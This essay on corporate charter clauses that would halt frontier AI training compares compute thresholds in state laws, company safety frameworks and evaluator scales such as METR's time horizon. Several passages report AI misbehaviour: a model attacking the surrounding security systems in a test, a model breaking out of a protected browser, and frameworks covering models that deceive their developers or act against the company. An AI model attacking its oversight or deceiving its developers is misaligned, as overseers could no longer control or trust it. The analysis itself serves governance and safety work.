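Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a frontier model had to involve both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, with a lower cost threshold for models distilled from a frontier model. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A dynamic charter clause adopted in January 2026 would have followed this change automatically, even though no AI developer had yet been required to comply with the original version.

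Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and the amended New York act, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's emergency management agency can recommend updates, but its first report is not due until January 2029, and the legislature would have to pass any change.

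*Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, points out that the Illinois figure is the same as the one in Executive Order 14110. The states copied the number into their own statutes instead of referring to the order, so Trump's revocation of it had no effect on their later laws. However, California and Illinois have no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and both limit their definitions to models trained on broad data for general use. A drafter who switched from the federal definition to a state one in 2025 would have lost coverage of specialised biology models.

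### The position in late 2026

No federal statute appeared to define frontier AI by December 2026. CIO Dive reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 for a federal programme to evaluate advanced models, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald.

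Federal politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and no federal law appears to have overridden the three states' definitions since then. *Regulating the Frontier*, which the American Enterprise Institute published in October 2026, compares all three as enacted legislation.

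If Congress overrode SB 53, the effect on a charter would depend on the charter's wording. California could no longer enforce the law against developers, but the definition would stay in the state's code until the Legislature repealed it, and a corporation can borrow a definition from an unenforceable law. Its management could still argue that "the Act" meant an act with legal force, so the charter should specify whether the law must have legal force for the reference to apply. The same wording would also cover the period before a law takes effect, as in New York and Illinois in December 2026.

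California may change its own approach first. On 18 November 2026, its governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced several AI bills. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of them, SB 27, includes limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, and the government would adjust those limits over time. Another, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

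### What a dynamic clause would have meant on four dates

The table shows what a dynamic statute clause would have referred to at the end of each month, except for the December 2026 column, which shows the start of the month. It treats the executive order as a statute and counts a law once it is signed, even if it is not yet in effect.

| Source | October 2023 | January 2025 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
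|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Nothing, after revocation on 20 January | Nothing | Nothing |
| **EU AI Act** | Nothing, since negotiations were continuing | 10^25 as a presumption | 10^25 as a presumption | 10^25 as a presumption, with no known amendment |
| **California SB 53** | Nothing | Nothing, since it was still a bill | 10^26 | 10^26, with the first recommendations due in January 2027 |
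| **New York RAISE Act** | Nothing | Nothing | 10^26 and over $100 million, or the test for distilled models; not yet in effect | Amended definition using 10^26, in effect from January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, since it was still a bill | 10^26, in effect from January 2027 |

Most of the early gaps would have done no harm, because a drafter would not normally refer to a law that did not exist. The gap left by the executive order would have mattered, because the order was the only one of these sources available in October 2023 and a clause that followed it would have lost its condition within 15 months. After the revocation, a corporation would have found no American replacement among these laws for eight months, until SB 53 was signed.

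The choice of source has also mattered more than any update so far. A clause that followed the EU's figure would have applied at a tenth of the compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois. None of the AI laws in the table had changed its main compute figure by December 2026, so static and dynamic references to the same unrepealed law would have given the same figure. The main difference between the two would have come from New York's change to its cost condition.

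### Whether regulators would keep the condition suitable

Regulators can draw on knowledge that stockholders voting on a charter amendment could not easily get. Before the 2006 change in export controls, for example, the Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed the government's computing needs and ran benchmark tests to find a better measure.

Governments also have to explain many of their decisions in public. Congress required a written justification for each change to the supercomputer threshold, so auditors could check the President's reasons. GAO found them inadequate in reports from 2000 and 2002, and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), but the government went ahead with the increases. Stockholders could likewise see from a public explanation that an official had loosened their halt trigger for poor reasons, but the explanation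 wouldn't give them a way to prevent it.

A legislature or agency is also more independent of a developer than the developer's own board. Under Vice Chancellor Laster's reasoning, this independence is the main legal advantage of the statute clause, because a corporation cannot rewrite a public law at will. The corporation can still lobby, and both the Itanium episode and the changes to SB 53 suggest that lobbying affects how governments set and update thresholds.

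AI companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25. But these companies were discussing laws that require disclosure. A developer whose charter required it to halt at the same threshold would have far more to lose from a lower figure, and might lobby differently. Legislators might also hesitate to lower a reporting threshold if they knew this would stop work at a large employer.

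Delay is a problem even when nobody objects to an update. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that a federal rulemaking with public comment takes several months to several years, and that White House review typically adds several months for significant rules. The supercomputer threshold that governments agreed on in December 2009 took 14 months to reach Congress. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about eightfold in 14 months.

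Courts can add further uncertainty. Until 2024, federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a dispute over what counts as a "small electric motor". In 2011 a court accepted the Energy Department's view that the term included motors of up to three horsepower, although manufacturers argued that anything above one was too powerful. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better. Congress can reduce this risk by expressly authorising an agency to define a term. The drafter of a dynamic compute clause should still specify whether the Regulator's figure applies while a lawsuit against it is pending, because a training run could finish before the court rules.

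### Definitions written to require reports

The largest difficulty is that none of the definitions in the table was meant to identify models that nobody should train. Like Executive Order 14110, the state laws mainly require disclosure. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish information about new models. Illinois also requires independent audits.

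One Illinois rule looks more like a halt trigger, although it doesn't depend on what a model can do. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A company can comply by filing the statement and paying a fee. The version of the bill that the Senate passed set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

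A law such as California's proposed SB 27 would fit the purpose better because its limits are intended to slow development. But a dynamic clause that followed it would add little while the law was in force, since the company would already have to obey the law. The clause might still cover training outside California or give stockholders another way to enforce the limit. If the legislature later repealed the law, the charter's limit would disappear too, just when stockholders might want their own restriction.

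## How AI companies have rewritten their own capability thresholds

A framework clause would take its condition from a document in which an AI company sets its own rules. Companies have changed these documents much more often than legislatures have changed AI laws. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

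Delaware law may not let a charter refer to such a document at all. A drafter who instead copies a threshold into the charter still needs to know how long similar wording has lasted and why companies replaced it.

### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy sorted both models and safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. A more dangerous model had a higher level and needed that level's safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0 limited the term "ASL" to groups of safeguards in October 2024 and listed dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds. Anthropic wanted to match its safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model.

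Suppose a charter clause adopted in 2023 had prohibited training "any ASL-3 model". Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that meant a model with certain dangerous abilities. After the October 2024 revision, the closest meaning was a model protected by ASL-3 safeguards. Read literally, a dynamic clause would then have stopped the corporation from training its better-protected models.

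Version 2.0 also reduced the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation to a "checkpoint". The term roughly means a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Under version 1.0, a model that reached the threshold automatically needed stronger safeguards, whereas reaching the checkpoint only prompted more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3 safeguards.

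Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified some tests in advance, whereas version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a case that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds. Anthropic explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Some changes followed Anthropic's own failures to comply. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic believed that the shorter one led to rushed testing. The company also admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer before the danger level. Version 2.0 replaced this fixed buffer with informal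 estimates.

If the deadline had been in a charter, the three-day delay would have been a breach, and changing the deadline would have required a stockholder vote. The vote might have been a waste, since Anthropic says the extra days produced better tests. But stockholders, rather than the company that missed the deadline, would have decided whether three months was too short.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because such models could speed up progress faster than Anthropic could assess the risks. In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic said the split clarified which abilities needed more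 than ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 2.1 also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Anthropic had concluded that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups. A charter clause that relied on this promise, such as one prohibiting models at "the next level, once the Framework defines it", might never have taken effect.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed a safeguard but did not change the capability thresholds. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and much less from a few employees who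 might steal the model. If a charter's dynamic clause let training continue once "the safeguards that the Framework requires" were in place, this change would have weakened the protection the clause required, even though its threshold was the same.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it lacked the required safeguards, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued with weaker protection, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic made the change in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

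The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. In one, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. In the other, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protection. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

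In Version 3.0, Anthropic also stopped defining the safeguards that future ASLs would require. It had found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risks. A list would be easier to enforce in a charter, because a judge could see whether the company had installed each control, whereas deciding whether the company's argument is "strong" requires expert judgement.

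On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower AI research threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then left that threshold out. The timing invites suspicion, although crossing the threshold would not have required a halt. Anthropic would have had to identify the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on those risks for Opus 4.6 anyway, and version 3.0 requires broader risk reports every three to six months.

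Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help protect its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences.

### Two thresholds that Anthropic kept revising

Version 3.0 set its threshold for AI research at compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, version 3.1 specified that it meant the rate of progress.

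The current policy illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the input does not always produce twice the progress.

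Anthropic wrote on its update page that the April revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy. Its changelog describes the revision as mostly a clarification, but with "some substantive changes". Stockholders with a dynamic clause would have had to compare the two versions of the policy to see whether and how their halt condition had changed.

Version 3.4 changed the threshold again in July 2026. The rate of progress must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. If progress would have fallen to half its earlier pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady, AI would have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. This would not meet the threshold, because progress would be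 no faster than before. The threshold can also be met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic's reason for the July change was that a steady pace may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. The company acknowledged that this "has proven difficult to operationalize", but declared the threshold met four months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A document published the day before said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

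The sample framework clause prohibits training a model that "reaches the Threshold", but Anthropic had declared that the company as a whole had met the threshold without naming a model that had. Management could therefore have argued that the clause did not apply to any model it was training. A drafter who borrows this threshold should require a halt when the corporation determines that the threshold "has been met", whether or not it names a model.

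The declaration is some evidence that Anthropic does not simply redefine thresholds to avoid crossing them. But it also committed Anthropic to fairly little, because the current policy requires a delay only in the two situations described above. A charter halt would bring back the old policy's incentive not to make such a declaration.

In version 2.1, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since a revision in May 2026, Anthropic considers whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Only weapons capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse count. Anthropic said the revision better matched the threat it was concerned about.

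It is hard to say whether the current wording is stricter than that of version 2.1. The current wording covers teams with millions of dollars, which are easier to assemble than a state programme, but it requires a more disastrous weapon and leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. If a charter automatically kept the stricter wording, somebody would have to decide which version was stricter.

The current wording also uses a fixed baseline, the specialists the team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Without this date, the threshold could become harder to reach as AI help became normal, because each new model would add less to what people could already do. A charter could fix a date in the same way without adopting anything else from the policy.

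### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 versions

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels. It requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any model that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Both versions therefore allowed work on a very dangerous model to continue if OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough.

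The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from its list of risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion through other policies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a generally critical comparison of the two versions, supported the removal but still expressed some concern about models that manipulate or deceive people.

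Other changes made the framework stronger or clearer. It now covers the risk that a model acts against OpenAI's wishes while the company is using it internally. The 2023 version had only one sentence on this risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the chemical and biological thresholds stronger and the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged despite new wording. He also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes, because it was incomplete.

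OpenAI replaced its "model autonomy" category with one for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in this category if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, its effect is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The High level for biological and chemical weapons also uses a dated baseline, the tools available in 2021.

The new "marginal risk" section lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer has already released a system that poses similar dangers. In that case, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to publish supporting information. The critical comparison called the idea reasonable but doubted that OpenAI would keep the promise. A charter that froze the whole 2025 framework would include this section, so a competitor's release could loosen the halt trigger without any change to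 the text. A drafter who wants the condition to stay fixed would have to leave the section out.

A charter would also need to specify which OpenAI document it refers to, because the company now has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI complies with laws such as the EU's AI Act, and may define catastrophic risk differently from the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

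### The Astra pause and the planned rewrite

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help
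- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. But the company later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause on Astra work that did not meet the new requirements is therefore better evidence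 that the framework's threshold can stop training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI still had to use judgement, since the threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many".

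OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient to release Astra. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing their task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. By then the company had also restarted its largest reinforcement learning run.

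A framework clause that used the Critical cybersecurity threshold, with no exception for safeguards, would have required the corporation to stop training Astra until stockholders amended the charter. But the clause might not have applied before 1 September, because a company that "cannot rule out" an ability has not found that its model "reaches" the threshold. The drafter could fix this by requiring a halt as soon as the company cannot rule out the ability. Adding an exception for sufficient safeguards would bring the clause closer to the framework, but it would also let OpenAI decide when the halt ended.

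OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and to reflect the abilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. The announcement listed new safeguards but no new capability thresholds, and on 1 September OpenAI judged Astra by the same two conditions as before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices and believed developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then, stockholders with a dynamic clause would have known for almost six weeks that their condition was likely to change, without knowing how.

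### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The first version included one for a model that could obtain resources and run copies of itself on rented computers. The February 2025 version dropped that level and added a section on models that deceive their developers. Anthropic had similarly reduced its own replication threshold four months earlier.

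In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two categories are not identical, but the companies evidently disagreed about how far such a framework should cover a model's influence on people. A charter clause that followed one company's framework would have adopted that company's position.

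Google DeepMind also said in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. A company that adopted a halt trigger would lose that flexibility.

### What a framework clause would have required

The table below assumes that a charter adopted each threshold on the date in the first column and required a halt when a model reached it.

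| Threshold and date of adoption | Revision | Static clause afterwards | Dynamic clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: autonomous replication** (September 2023) | October 2024: reduced to a checkpoint | Halt at the 2023 threshold | Probably no halt, because a checkpoint is not a threshold |
| **Anthropic: AI research** (October 2024) | March 2025: split in two | Halt at the 2024 threshold | Unclear which threshold applies |
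| | February 2026: replaced | Same | Halt if AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| | April 2026: clarified | Same | Halt if progress in AI capabilities doubles, but not if only researchers' productivity does |
| | July 2026: narrowed | Same | No halt if AI only prevents progress from slowing |
| **OpenAI: persuasion, critical level** (December 2023) | April 2025: removed | Halt at the 2023 level | No halt |
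| **OpenAI: cybersecurity, critical level** (December 2023) | April 2025: reworded | Halt at the 2023 level | Halt at nearly the same level |
| | August 2026: rewrite announced | Same | Same until a new threshold takes effect |

The static clause would not always have been better. If Anthropic was right about autonomous replication, a charter that froze the 2023 threshold would have stopped training over abilities that did not even need ASL-3 safeguards. A static clause on AI research would have kept a condition that Anthropic found increasingly difficult to assess. The choice between a static and a dynamic clause would have made little difference only for cybersecurity, which is also the threshold that OpenAI applied.

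### Correcting a threshold or escaping it

The companies may have revised their thresholds to correct first versions written before they understood the dangers. Many of the problems they describe are real. For example, the phrase about compressing two years of progress had two meanings. Independent critics also approved of some of OpenAI's changes. Several revisions added duties, such as Anthropic's AI research threshold and the power Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026 to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

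A less favourable explanation is that a company will redefine its duty when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic extended a deadline it had missed and ended its pause commitment as its models were becoming harder to clear. It needed no outside approval for either change. The commitments it gave up included the two that could have burdened it most, which were to pause alone and to install specific safeguards.

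OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this second explanation. Before announcing a rewrite, the company applied its existing threshold, admitted that Astra might have reached it, and stopped some work. It said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the framework let OpenAI decide when its safeguards were sufficient, and the company released Astra within about a month. This is little evidence of how it would treat a threshold that required a halt with no time limit.

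Comparing the documents cannot show why a company changed a threshold, because it could publish the same text and explanation whether it was correcting a bad threshold or escaping an inconvenient one. Timing does not show the motive either, because a company has the most to gain from changing a threshold when a model is close to it, which is also when its staff study the wording most carefully and find its faults.

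Internal records would be better evidence, especially earlier drafts, test results from the time and minutes of the board meeting that approved the change. Stockholders might obtain the minutes under section 220, but under a dynamic framework clause the new threshold would already be in force by the time they read them.

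## How evaluators' tests and scales change

An evaluator clause can refer to a score on a named test, a position on a scale the evaluator maintains, or the evaluator's overall judgement that a model has some ability. Delaware law more readily allows a charter to rely on a finding about a particular model than on an outside set of rules. But a finding is only as useful as the test, scale or judgement behind it, and evaluators have changed all three within the past two years.

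### Scores on named tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show which strong models are better.

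A saturated test can still set off a halt. If a charter had prohibited training any model that scored above 50% on Tier 4, a model would have met that condition within 14 months of the test's launch. But new frontier models would then routinely exceed 50%, including those whose mathematical skill posed no danger, and the company could not use the test to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, lost its value for other reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Seeing problems in training raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so a drafter could not correct for both by moving the threshold in one direction. Companies kept reporting results, including Anthropic,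 which in April reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview.

A reissued test can leave a charter's wording unclear. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with tools allowed. The exam's makers also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. A charter that set its limit at "70% on Humanity's Last Exam" would not specify which questions to use or whether the model could use tools.

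### METR's time horizon

A scale can outlast any one test because the evaluator can add harder tasks while keeping the same unit. The best-known example is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits this curve to the results:

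p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time a human needs for it, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmarks.

The drafter has to choose a reliability level as well as a task length. If h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope of the fitted success curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with an h of eight hours and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of two hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% reliability and a little over one hour for 80%.

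METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against some common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work by itself. The tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon would be a poor halt trigger for biological weapons. A 50% horizon also hides a lot of variation between tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

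### A three-hour trigger under two versions

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It also moved to different testing software. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or let a model get credit without doing the work.

Suppose a charter adopted in December 2025 banned training any model with a 50% time horizon above three hours. The table shows how that limit would apply to four models, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

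| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Above three hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | Neither version |
| **o3** | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | Neither version |
| **GPT-5** | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | New version only |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | Both versions |

The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. If OpenAI had still been training it under this charter, a dynamic evaluator clause would have stopped the work, while a static one would have let it continue. The static clause would also have kept the 15 tasks METR had removed, and somebody would have had to keep the old testing software running.

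Three hours lies inside both of GPT-5's confidence intervals, so METR's data never established which side of the limit the model was on. A more cautious drafter could base the trigger on the upper end of the interval, which would have required a halt under both versions. But the upper end can move more than the central estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from about 21 hours to 12 when METR added more long tasks, so a 16-hour trigger based on it would have required a halt only under the old version.

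### How much depends on the analysis

METR can also change a score without changing any tasks. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A static clause adopted in February would arguably have preserved the mistake, since "the tests and scale that the Evaluator used on the Adoption Date" included it.

Later that month METR (2026) published an analysis of how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. Whether it met a ten-hour trigger would therefore have depended on whether the public tasks were included, and METR regards either choice as reasonable. Most of the gap came from a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told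 METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

In the same analysis, METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, and the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine. The added successes on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A developer could in principle move a model below a trigger's limit by making it more reliable at trivial work.

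An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found similar sensitivity when it allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A halt trigger uses the horizon, the less robust of these two results, because it depends on the level a model has reached rather than on how fast the field is moving.

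The steady growth in horizons limits the effect of these errors. Under the January task set, horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the 55% revision to GPT-5's horizon corresponds to less than three months of progress, and an error by a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months. A trigger based on this scale could stop the wrong model but would probably apply within months of when its drafters intended, while a fixed compute threshold can miss capable models for years.

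Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve, which matters to a drafter who chooses a limit by extending the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI models. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

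### When models outgrow the scale

The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new tasks soon proved too short. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated and gave a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the central estimate of about 12 hours literally.

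On 8 May, just over three months after releasing the set, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, again with a wide interval, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A static clause with a 24-hour limit would have become very hard to apply, because the evaluator could not have used the old tasks to establish that the company's next model had passed 24 hours.

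On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, on the abilities that matter for AI research, which adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A dynamic clause would have automatically adopted this longer range, along with any other changes METR made at the same time.

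### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a broader scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number using the equation from Ho and colleagues described earlier. Every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty are estimated together, so adding new models or benchmarks can change an old model's capability estimate even if nobody has retested it.

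Suppose a model scored 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.0 and an α of 2. The equation gives it a capability of 1.5, since σ(2 × 0.5) is about 73%. If results from newer models then indicate that the benchmark's difficulty is 0.9, the first model's capability falls to 1.4. That drop equals about two months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. The shift would be smaller for a model with scores on many other benchmarks, because its estimate would also depend on those scores.

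A charter that used this index would need to specify a dated release of the data and the calculation. Otherwise, a model could cross the limit because of other models' results. The charter would also need to specify who calculates the score, because Anthropic produces its own version from a mix of public and internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

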